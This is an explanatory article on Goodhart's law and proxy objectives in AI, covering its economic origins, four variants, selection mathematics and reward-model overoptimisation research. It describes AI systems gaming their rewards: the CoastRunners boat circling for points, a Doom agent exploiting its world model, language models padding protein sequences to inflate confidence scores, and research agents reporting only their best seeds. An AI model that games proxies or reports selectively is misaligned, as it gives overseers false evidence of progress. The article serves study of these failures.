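# Goodhart's Law and Proxy Objectives in AI Agents, from Simulators to Scientific Research

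## What Goodhart's law says and why AI agents run into it

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once a person or system optimizes for it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the remark about monetary policy in 1975, and writers on education, management, science and artificial intelligence have since adopted it. It matters for AI because designers seldom train or judge a system on exactly what they want. They use a number instead, such as a game score or a benchmark result, and the system gets better at raising that number.

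### CoastRunners and the basic terms

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes one of the best-known examples, from a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that points would reflect good racing, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The program they trained on the score found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its movement to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than is possible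 by completing the course normally.

The program learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. An *agent* acts in an *environment*, which here is the game with its track, boats and targets. It receives a *reward*, a number that depends on what happens, which here is the points. The agent learns a *policy*, the rule by which it chooses its actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, whether or not the boat wins the race.

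Racing well was the *true objective*, meaning what the designers wanted achieved, whether or not anyone could measure it. The score was a *proxy*, a measurable quantity they used in its place. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose owner wants everything put back where it belongs. The robot's reward depends on how little clutter is visible, so it may learn to hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets.

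Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect using two functions. G(s) is the value of the true objective in a state s, and M(s) is the value of the proxy. The decision-maker does not know enough to act on G directly, so they pick a threshold c and accept only states where M(s) ≥ c. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse.

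Raising c increases *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard a process searches for high values of the proxy. Training longer, picking the best of many candidates and planning further ahead also increase it. If s is one complete run of CoastRunners, the runs accepted at a low threshold presumably include many in which the boat makes its way around the course, since the designers placed the targets along the route. Once c exceeds the best score that normal racing can give, none of the accepted runs is a normal race. The score differed from the objective all along, but this did little harm until the search was strong enough to find runs that exploit the difference. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, makes the general point that optimisation amplifies slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want.

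### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law began as a remark about central banks. In the early 1970s, many of them started setting targets for the money supply as a step towards their real aim of controlling inflation. Each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate (a particular way of counting the money in an economy) that had so far kept the most stable relationship with national income and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, partly because of the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74. But Goodhart recalls in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the aggregates that the authorities had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he said that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...".

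Goodhart meant his law as a humorous throwaway line, based on limited observation rather than deeper analysis. He later explained it in terms of incentives. People who know that the authorities are using a number to guide their decisions usually have a reason to change their behaviour to meet it. The authorities also want to show that they hit their targets, so they may ignore manipulation when they notice it.

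The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits him with noting the problem first and Goodhart with finding it independently. Campbell's law concerns social indicators such as crime rates and test scores. The more officials use an indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. One of Campbell's examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test.

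People usually quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, from her 1997 article on audit in British universities, *'Improving ratings'*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

These are three different claims. Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities, and it doesn't explain why the relationship fails. Campbell's is about people under pressure, and it adds a second harm, to the activity being measured. In Texarkana, the scores lost their meaning and the teaching also got worse. Strathern's wording leaves out the statistics, the people and any question of degree. Read literally, it is too strong, because if every measure failed on becoming a target, no reward function could train anything, whereas OpenAI grants that imperfect proxies often work well. Campbell's "the more" fits the AI case better because it makes the problem a matter of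 degree. Manheim and Garrabrant likewise say that Goodhart effects matter more when more power is directed at optimising the proxy.

The pressure on a proxy can also come from people outside the system. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), co-written by the economist the law is named after, models a statistician who fits a prediction rule to honest data and makes it public. The model is intended for uses such as consumer credit scoring. The people the rule will judge then alter their own data, at some cost to themselves, to get a better prediction, and a statistician who ignores this predicts too favourably. In CoastRunners, by contrast, all the pressure came from the training procedure.

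### Why designers use proxies

Even careful designers often cannot reward the true objective directly.

Sometimes the desired outcome is too rare to learn from. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so a boat may never finish a race and never receive a reward given only at the finish line. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, interpret the CoastRunners targets as reward shaping and point out that shaping can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns a value to every situation in the game and rewards the agent only for the change in value from one situation to the next. If a boat circles back to where it started, its gains and losses cancel, so the lap earns nothing overall (leaving aside any discounting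 of later rewards). CoastRunners instead rewarded each hit on a target, so the boat earned more with every lap of the lagoon.

In other cases the objective takes too much work to measure, or the measurement comes too late. A person could watch every run and judge the racing, but training an agent can take far more runs than anyone has time to watch. A common solution is to collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second model to predict them. That model's output is then used as the reward, but it is also a proxy, because it can differ from what the judges would have said. Central banks were in a similar position. They cared about inflation, but the money supply was something they could hope to manage in the meantime.

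Some objectives are hard to state, even when a small child could understand the task from a single demonstration. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot-arm task in which the designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. Instead of stacking the block, which is fairly difficult, the agent flipped it over so that its bottom face was on top. A fuller statement of the task would add that the red block's top face must be above its bottom face, and that the bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. Each condition is obvious once someone has seen it violated, but the designer has to think of all of them when writing the reward.

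### The four variants

Proxies fail in more than one way, and a remedy for one failure may do nothing for another. Manheim and Garrabrant, expanding on a post that Garrabrant published in December 2017, distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law:

- Regressional: choosing the highest scores also chooses favourable error in the measure.
- Extremal: the link between proxy and objective fails at values far from those where anyone observed it.
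- Causal: acting on the proxy leaves the objective unmoved, because the two were correlated for another reason.
- Adversarial: a party with its own goal exploits the fact that a measure is in use.

The variants often occur together, and they cover more than Goodhart's remark did. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to the 2017 post, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category and that the regressional variant does not feel like part of the original law. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match what was originally discussed. Goodhart's explanation, that people adjust their behaviour to meet a target, is closest to the adversarial variant.

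Still, the regressional variant deserves Goodhart's name more than the objection implies. Central banks chose the monetary aggregates whose past relationships looked most stable. When someone picks the best-looking record out of several, part of what looked good was probably luck, so this selection alone could explain some of the disappointment that Goodhart noticed.

### Goodhart's law, reward hacking and incompetence

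Goodhart's law is a claim about how measures behave under optimization pressure. *Reward hacking* is a behaviour in which an agent obtains reward through *shortcuts*, which raise the metric without a matching gain in the true objective. Many researchers call this specification gaming, because the agent satisfies the letter of the designers' specification.

Goodhart's law and the exploitation of proxies by agents do not always occur together. If a team trains two hundred agents, tests each once on a noisy benchmark and keeps the top scorer, the winner's score will probably overstate its ability. This is the regressional variant of the law, but no agent took a shortcut. If a designer types a reward with the wrong sign, the agent will collect reward for doing the opposite of what the designer wanted. No statistical regularity has collapsed in this case, because the reward never tracked the designer's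 goal.

Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples of reward hacking by 2020. Dharna and colleagues present 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, drawn from the work of more than 100 researchers. Some are cases of reward hacking and others are genuine discoveries. They argue that foundation models, which are large models trained on internet-scale data, have not eliminated these failures and can make them worse. Such collections show that reward hacking occurs in many kinds of system, but they don't show how often, because people are more likely to report runs that surprised them than runs that went as planned.

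A solution can be surprising without being a shortcut. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol so unconventional that some Go players wondered whether the operator had made a mistake. The move proved pivotal, and AlphaGo won the game. The designers wanted AlphaGo to win and rewarded it for winning, so there was no gap between goal and reward to exploit. The same sort of search produced the flipped Lego block, but there the reward left out part of what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place the two on a spectrum and say that they have no objective way of telling such solutions apart, so in practice someone has to know what the designers wanted.

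Incompetence is a different failure from exploiting a proxy, though the two can look the same from outside. An incompetent agent does poorly on both the proxy and the true objective, and more training is the natural remedy. The CoastRunners boat burned, crashed and went the wrong way, which would look to a spectator like an inability to steer, but its score showed skill, because hitting three targets just as they reappear takes good timing. More training on the same score would, if anything, have made the boat better at circling in the lagoon.

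For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues attribute the fault to the task specification rather than the learning algorithm. They add that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that is very different from the intended one and that a poorer algorithm would miss, leaving the poorer algorithm closer to what the designer wanted. Good behavior from a weak agent is therefore little evidence that its reward is sound, and a reward that worked for years may start to fail when a stronger agent trains on it.

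## Selecting on a noisy measure: the regressional variant

The regressional variant can arise whenever selection relies on scores that depend partly on luck, such as which questions happened to be on a test. It doesn't require a clever agent or a badly chosen reward. How much the top score overstates the winner's true quality depends on the size of the errors and how often large ones occur.

### How much of a high score is luck

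Let V be a candidate's true value and E the error in measuring it, so that the proxy is U = V + E. Assume V and E are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. We want to find the average true value of candidates with score u.

To find out, look for a number k that makes the remainder V − kU uncorrelated with U. The covariance of V with U is var(V), because E is independent of V, and the variance of U is var(V) + var(E). The covariance of the remainder with U is therefore var(V) − k(var(V) + var(E)), which is zero when k = var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)). When normal variables of this kind are uncorrelated they are also independent, so the remainder averages zero at every score. This gives:

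average V at score u = u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a version that allows for averages other than zero.

If both variances are 1, then k is one half, and on average half of any score is luck. The standard deviation of U is √2, or about 1.41, and the largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. On average, the candidate with the highest U out of 100 therefore has a U of about 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.55 but a V of about 1.77. Selecting on V itself would give a V of about 2.51. So U overstates the winner's V by about 1.77, and the winner's V is about 0.73 lower than the best candidate's.

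With 10,000 candidates, the winner scores about 5.45 and is worth about 2.72. Under these assumptions, searching more candidates increases both the overstatement and the winner's average true value. Garrabrant's 2017 post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, therefore calls this by far the most benign of the four variants and still recommends choosing the candidate with the highest proxy value. That advice assumes all the scores are equally reliable. A candidate that scores 3 with an error variance of 1 is worth 1.5 on average, while one that scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25 is worth 1.6.

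The correlation between score and value weakens among the top candidates, as Goodhart predicted. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that for normal distributions it falls to zero as selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this outcome "benign" because the goal keeps rising.

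Decision theorists call this effect the optimiser's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased. In its simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of one, so the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their simulations that the disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, presumably because errors then determine the ranking less often. Their remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the value expected before measuring, which in the example above means multiplying the score by k. *Embedded Agency* considers the regressional variant the easiest to beat for this reason ("just use Bayes!"), but the correction requires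 knowing how noisy the measure is.

### When the error has heavy tails

The reassuring result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1 percent of the values more than four standard deviations above the average are more than five above it. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the chance of a large value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. For example, if the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³ for every x from 1 upwards, about half of the errors above 4 are also above 5.

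The table compares this error with the normal one, with V as before. The power-law error averages 1.5 instead of zero, which doesn't affect the ranking, and its variance is 0.75, slightly smaller than the normal error's.

| Candidates accepted | Average V, normal error | Average V, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Top thousandth | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Top millionth | 3.5 | 0.03 |

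Mild selection works equally well in both columns. Under strict selection with the power-law error, a very high score almost always comes from an ordinary candidate with a huge error, because huge errors are much more common than huge values of V.

A high overall correlation between measure and goal gives little protection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, when errors are thick-tailed, accepting less than a certain fraction of candidates can be counterproductive. If the correlation is 0.9, that fraction is about 49 percent. To select the top 1 percent safely, the correlation would have to be about 0.99995.

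*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this reasoning to language models trained on a reward learned from human judgements. Such training usually penalizes KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Developers hope that staying close to the starting model will keep the learned reward accurate enough.

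Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting model's reward is heavy-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. One such policy raises the combined probability of all outputs with a reward above some very large number t to c/t. Those outputs then add at least about c to the average reward. As t grows, the change affects a smaller share of outputs and the KL divergence approaches zero. If the heavy tail comes from the error and V is light-tailed, the policy's average V is hardly higher than the starting model's. The proof doesn't assume that error and value are independent. It shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, which may allow V to grow too.

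They also analyse selection by a threshold on U, and here they do assume independence. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, the average V of the accepted candidates falls back to that of unselected candidates as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average V rises without limit. "Catastrophic" here means that selection loses all its benefit. Thomas and Kwa note in an earlier post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), that selection with an independent error never does worse on average than a random pick.

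One objection is that real errors may be light-tailed or bounded, and experiments by Kwa and colleagues partly support it. They examined two open reward models. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts written by a language model looked approximately normal, though its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. They also searched directly for high-reward strings, but the best ones were so improbable under the starting model that using them even 1 percent of the time would incur a large penalty for almost no reward. Any model that reads texts of limited length also has a finite set of possible inputs, so its reward has a maximum. But if that maximum is far above the scores that a search reaches, the error behaves like a heavy-tailed one over the whole range that matters, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge.

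Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal and the measure is exact, except for mediocre candidates with V between −1 and 1, whose scores have a normal error with variance 4. The error is unbiased and light-tailed, but nearly all the candidates with extreme scores are mediocre because only their scores can be inflated by error. Strict selection therefore cannot raise the average V above 1. Correlation between V and E can also make the multiplier in the normal formula negative. If c is their covariance, the multiplier becomes (var(V) + c) / (var(V) + var(E) + 2c). With var(V) = 1, var(E) = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so a higher score predicts a lower value.

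Gao and colleagues saw the true reward rise and then fall as they optimised learned reward models. Independent, light-tailed error cannot explain this pattern. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and value is the likely reason, while Gao and colleagues mainly blame the extremal variant. The two explanations are compatible, since a reward model that goes wrong on unusual outputs makes errors that depend on the output.

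### Best of many seeds, checkpoints and submissions

Machine-learning researchers routinely make this kind of selection. Training depends on a random seed, a number that sets random elements such as a network's starting weights, and each run can produce many checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages. Anyone who reports only the best seed or checkpoint is reporting the highest U. People may do this out of habit, and research agents sometimes do it deliberately.

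The effect can be as large as the improvements that papers report. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) scanned 10,000 seeds for a computer-vision model and found that the best and worst accuracy differed by nearly 2 percent, more than researchers in the field usually require to call a result significant. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) found that, across 2,047 datasets, reporting the best of ten seeds inflated the AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) by 0.045 on average. The inflation vanished once datasets reached about 5,000 rows, as expected of random error.

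Selection can also make a method look useful when it lowers accuracy on most seeds. *Phantom Gains* (2026) reports results for self-training, in which a model learns from the answers it gives most often. Accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 percentage points on three seeds, so publishing only the best run would suggest a 4-point gain.

Companies can select among whole models in the same way. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes providers that tested several variants privately on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, and published only the best. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. Some of that gain may reflect skill rather than luck, because the simulated variants also differed in true skill. But a rival that submits a single model can't benefit from picking the luckiest or most skilled of several variants.

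When a system repeatedly modifies itself and keeps whatever scores better, the errors can build up. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions. Each round produced four rewrites, and the best one was kept if it beat the current version on a small set of test items. With 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on items the loop had never used. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

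In Hu and Tang's model, noise alone can also cause decline. The derivation above compared candidates from one pool, with none already in place. In a loop, each proposal competes with a version that may already be good, and after the first rewrite only 4 to 39 percent of proposals were real improvements. Suppose proposals change accuracy by −2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 6. By Hu and Tang's formula, a proposal is worth accepting only if its measured gain exceeds 2 × 36/4 = 18 points. A loop that accepts any positive measured gain will often lower its accuracy while recording gains. This calculation assumes new test items in every round. Hu and Tang saw such a decline in some exploratory runs that reused the same items, but it did not recur in their pre-registered study.

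### What a fresh test repairs

Suppose a team picks the best of 100 candidates and tests the winner again on new questions. The second score is V plus a new error, which averages zero because it did not affect the choice. The winner that first scored 3.55 will therefore average its true value, 1.77, on the second test. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) accordingly classes choosing a seed by its score on validation data, which researchers keep separate from the final test, as safe.

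A fresh test corrects the reported score but doesn't improve the choice. To choose better, the team needs to reduce the noise in the scores it uses for selection. If it averaged four independent scores for each candidate, the top scorer among 100 would be worth about 2.24 instead of 1.77. The fresh score is also noisy. Hu and Tang found that testing on 64 unused items removed the average bias from a loop's reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. The bias returns if the team retests its top 20 candidates and reports the best second score.

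The new error must also be independent of the old one. A reward model makes the same error each time it scores the same text, so running it again doesn't help. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) reviews studies that fit a model to data, use it to choose a policy and then estimate how well the policy would do. It finds that even training a separate evaluation model on held-out data does not rule out spurious gains unless the models meet strict conditions.

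In the other variants, part of the gap between the score and the true value is not random. The score becomes U = V + B + E, where B is the part of the gap that recurs every time someone applies the measure. A fresh test replaces E but leaves B in place, so it estimates V + B. The CoastRunners boat would do well on every retest of the game's score, because circling in the lagoon earns points every time. Detecting B requires a different measure, such as whether the boat finishes the race.

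## Pushing a measure beyond its tested range: the extremal variant

In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, a measure passes tests on ordinary candidates but fails once a search reaches unusual ones. This happens when the recurring part of the measure's error, B, is close to zero for ordinary candidates and large for unusual ones.

*Embedded Agency* compares the regressional variant to interpolation, which means estimating a value between observed points, and the extremal variant to extrapolation, which means estimating a value beyond them. It describes the extremal variant as harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation gets stronger, often with little or no warning.

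### An example with three outputs

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example that can be worked out by hand. A language model answers a prompt with one of three outputs. The true value of an output is the probability that it is acceptable. The proxy reward puts 60 percent of its weight on true value and 40 percent on a spurious feature that raised scores in the training data but has nothing to do with acceptability.

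| Output | Share of the model's answers | True value | Spurious feature | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Answer C has the lowest true value but the highest proxy reward. The model rarely gives C, so the correlation between proxy and true value is still 0.88 over the answers it normally gives. The proxy ranks A and B correctly, and someone who checks 30 random answers has a 55 percent chance of never seeing C.

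Suppose a developer now generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward:

| Answers generated | Average proxy reward of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 19 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With four answers, C appears in only 8 percent of batches, so selection mostly means choosing A over B, and the true value rises. With 100 answers, C appears in 87 percent of batches and is selected whenever it appears. The proxy reward never falls, so a developer who watches only the proxy sees steady progress.

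Gans's own version uses training instead of selection. The trained model's probability for each output is proportional to its original probability times exp(r/λ), where r is the proxy reward and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. As λ shrinks, the average true value first rises, to about 0.86 when λ is near 0.035, and then falls. It drops below its starting value only when λ is under about 0.008, and it ends at 0.4 as nearly all the probability moves to C.

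Retesting would not expose the problem, because C earns 0.64 every time. The example depends on C beating A by 0.02. If C's proxy reward were 0.61, no amount of optimisation against this proxy would do harm. This kind of harm occurs when the measure overrates an unusual candidate by enough for it to win, which is much more likely with billions of possible outputs than with three.

### Why learned models are prone to this

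Many proxies are learned models. Training corrects such a model's errors only where there are examples, and elsewhere its output depends on how it extrapolates from them. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may score longer answers higher without limit, even though extra words add nothing beyond some length.

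Optimisers tend to move towards the places where such errors occur. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual course of training. At first, high proxy reward goes with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

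A learned model can score unfamiliar inputs too high or too low, but a search for high-scoring candidates tends to select those whose scores are too high, as in the optimiser's curse.

Hand-written measures can fail the same way, for example when a simulator has a bug that matters only in states normal runs never reach.

### An agent trained inside a learned model of Doom

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent for a scenario of the video game Doom in which monsters across the room shoot fireballs and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average above 750 counts as solving the task.

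Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs of the game in which an agent moved at random. They used the recordings to train a world model, a set of neural networks that predicted the next frame, in compressed form, and whether the agent would die. They then trained a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside the world model and put it into the real game. Survival in the world model was the proxy for the true objective, survival in the game.

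In early experiments, the agent learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from ever firing during some runs. If a fireball started to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving, which doesn't work in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the world model was only an approximation and did not even track the number of monsters correctly. They say that policies that do well in such a model but fail in the game usually visit states far from the training data. An agent moving at random presumably seldom made the movements that put out fireballs, so the recordings did little to correct the model's predictions for those movements. The controller also received the world model's internal state as input. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to letting a player read the game engine's memory, which makes the game's flaws easier to find.

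Their remedy was to make the world model more random, using a setting called temperature. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it in 100 runs of the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the world model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

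In the real game, the controllers with almost perfect scores in the world model did slightly worse than an agent that moves at random, which scores 210. At a temperature of 0.10, the controller needed no skill to score well in the world model, because the monsters there never fire, whatever the agent does. The sampling never reaches the outcomes in which a fireball forms, so any policy survives and training does not reward dodging.

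The results at higher temperatures are more informative about exploitation. Between 1.00 and 1.15, the score in the world model fell while the score in the real game rose. A trick that depends on the model responding in one particular way becomes unreliable when its responses vary, but dodging still works. Too much randomness made the task too hard to learn, so someone had to find the right temperature. The world model's scores couldn't be used to choose it, because they were highest at 0.10, the worst setting in the real game.

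For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber propose alternating between the real game and the world model. The trained agent plays the real game, its new experience goes into the world model's training data, and training resumes inside the improved model. This extends the data to situations the optimised agent has reached.

### Reward models pushed past their peak

The standard measurement of this effect in language models is a 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, which used GPT-3-generation models. They wanted to track the true reward while optimising a learned one, but collecting enough human judgements was too expensive. They therefore replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and defined its score as the true reward.

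Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers from the unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself.

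They measured optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised and the original model. This is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, averaged over many outputs of the optimised model. If nothing has changed, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. If every output that the optimised model produces has become ten times as likely, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000.

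KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so the formulas use its square root, d. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the gain in gold reward, R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold reward would climb if the proxy stayed accurate, and β describes how fast that gain shrinks. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

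For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd. It is zero at the peak, d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. The gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the divergence.

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at a divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 answers. Losing the whole gain would take a divergence of 25, or about 200 billion answers. With these values, best-of-n would therefore require too much computation long before it lost the whole gain. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because in these experiments its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

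Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The gold score declined smoothly, in contrast to the sudden failure that *Embedded Agency* warns of. But the prediction required gold scores, which developers do not have when the true objective is what people want. The proxy score alone would not have revealed the decline, because it kept rising after the gold score peaked.

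Larger proxy models had a smaller β, which Gao and colleagues interpret as greater robustness on unfamiliar outputs. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues also expected the larger of two language models to over-optimise sooner, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's, though it gained less from optimisation. KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods, since reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for a similar effect.

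The curves also suggest how much fresh data could help. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal stages and train a new proxy on new judgements before each one. If α and β stay the same and the stage distances sum to d, the total gain for reinforcement learning is k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), which equals d(α − β log d + β log k). Retraining thus adds βd log k. This offsets the decline governed by β, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to the extremal variant, but it does not reduce regressional error. They did not test this calculation, and it must fail for large k because the gain cannot grow forever.

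### What the gold model leaves out, and what later work changed

A gold model makes the experiment affordable but leaves out part of the problem. Gao and colleagues note that their setup omits the gap between the labels people give and what they want. People may, for example, prefer an answer that only looks right. Reward models may also resemble each other more than any of them resembles a person. The proxies and the gold model were all versions of GPT-3, so they may share some errors, and a shortcut that both overrate would count as a real improvement. The gold model was also trained on limited data, so its scores are extrapolations when the policy has moved far from its starting point. The exact shape of the decline is therefore less certain than the fact that proxy and gold scores diverge.

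Later work has found the same pattern in direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to human-written ones. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. They also tried correcting for answer length, a known shortcut, during training. This changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate, but other shortcuts evidently remained, because it did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

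Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. Its experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that each proxy could reach grew in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. When the labels contained no errors, this rule explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. Log M without the square root fit the data almost as well (99.0 against 99.2 percent for the smallest proxy), so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

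Their explanation treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers and gives no information about the others. The best of 2M draws is on average no more than σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean, so no use of the data can gain more than that. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises this ceiling by only 38 percent. A KL divergence of K imposes another ceiling, σ√(2K), and the lower of the two applies, so once K passes roughly log M, more optimisation cannot help.

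This explains why the true reward levels off, but not why it falls. Aouad and colleagues come close to the ceiling with a proxy that equals the expected true reward given the data, and optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the average true reward. In their model, the average can fall only if the proxy misestimates the expected true reward, as a reward model does when it extrapolates badly. This supports the view that the extremal variant, and not noise alone, causes the decline. Aouad and colleagues also relied on a gold model, and they leave tests with human preferences and policy training to future work.

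Over-optimisation can also be obvious to anyone who reads the outputs. Researchers at OpenAI accidentally over-optimised a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment, and its completions ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. The story usually led to the party naturally, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

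### Protein designs and predicted confidence

Protein designers depend on learned models because laboratory tests are expensive. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and a designer may start with a shape and look for a sequence that folds into it. Before making a protein, designers run its sequence through a structure predictor, a neural network that predicts the shape. The predictor also outputs a confidence score, pLDDT, from 0 to 100. Designers use pLDDT as a proxy for how likely the sequence is to fold as predicted.

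In *RosettaSearch*, Kshirsagar, Nie and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly revise protein sequences using scores from the predictor RosettaFold3. The language models found ways to raise pLDDT without improving the design. They repeated high-scoring amino acids and short motifs, made sequences far too short or too long, and appended long runs of harmless amino acids such as alanine.

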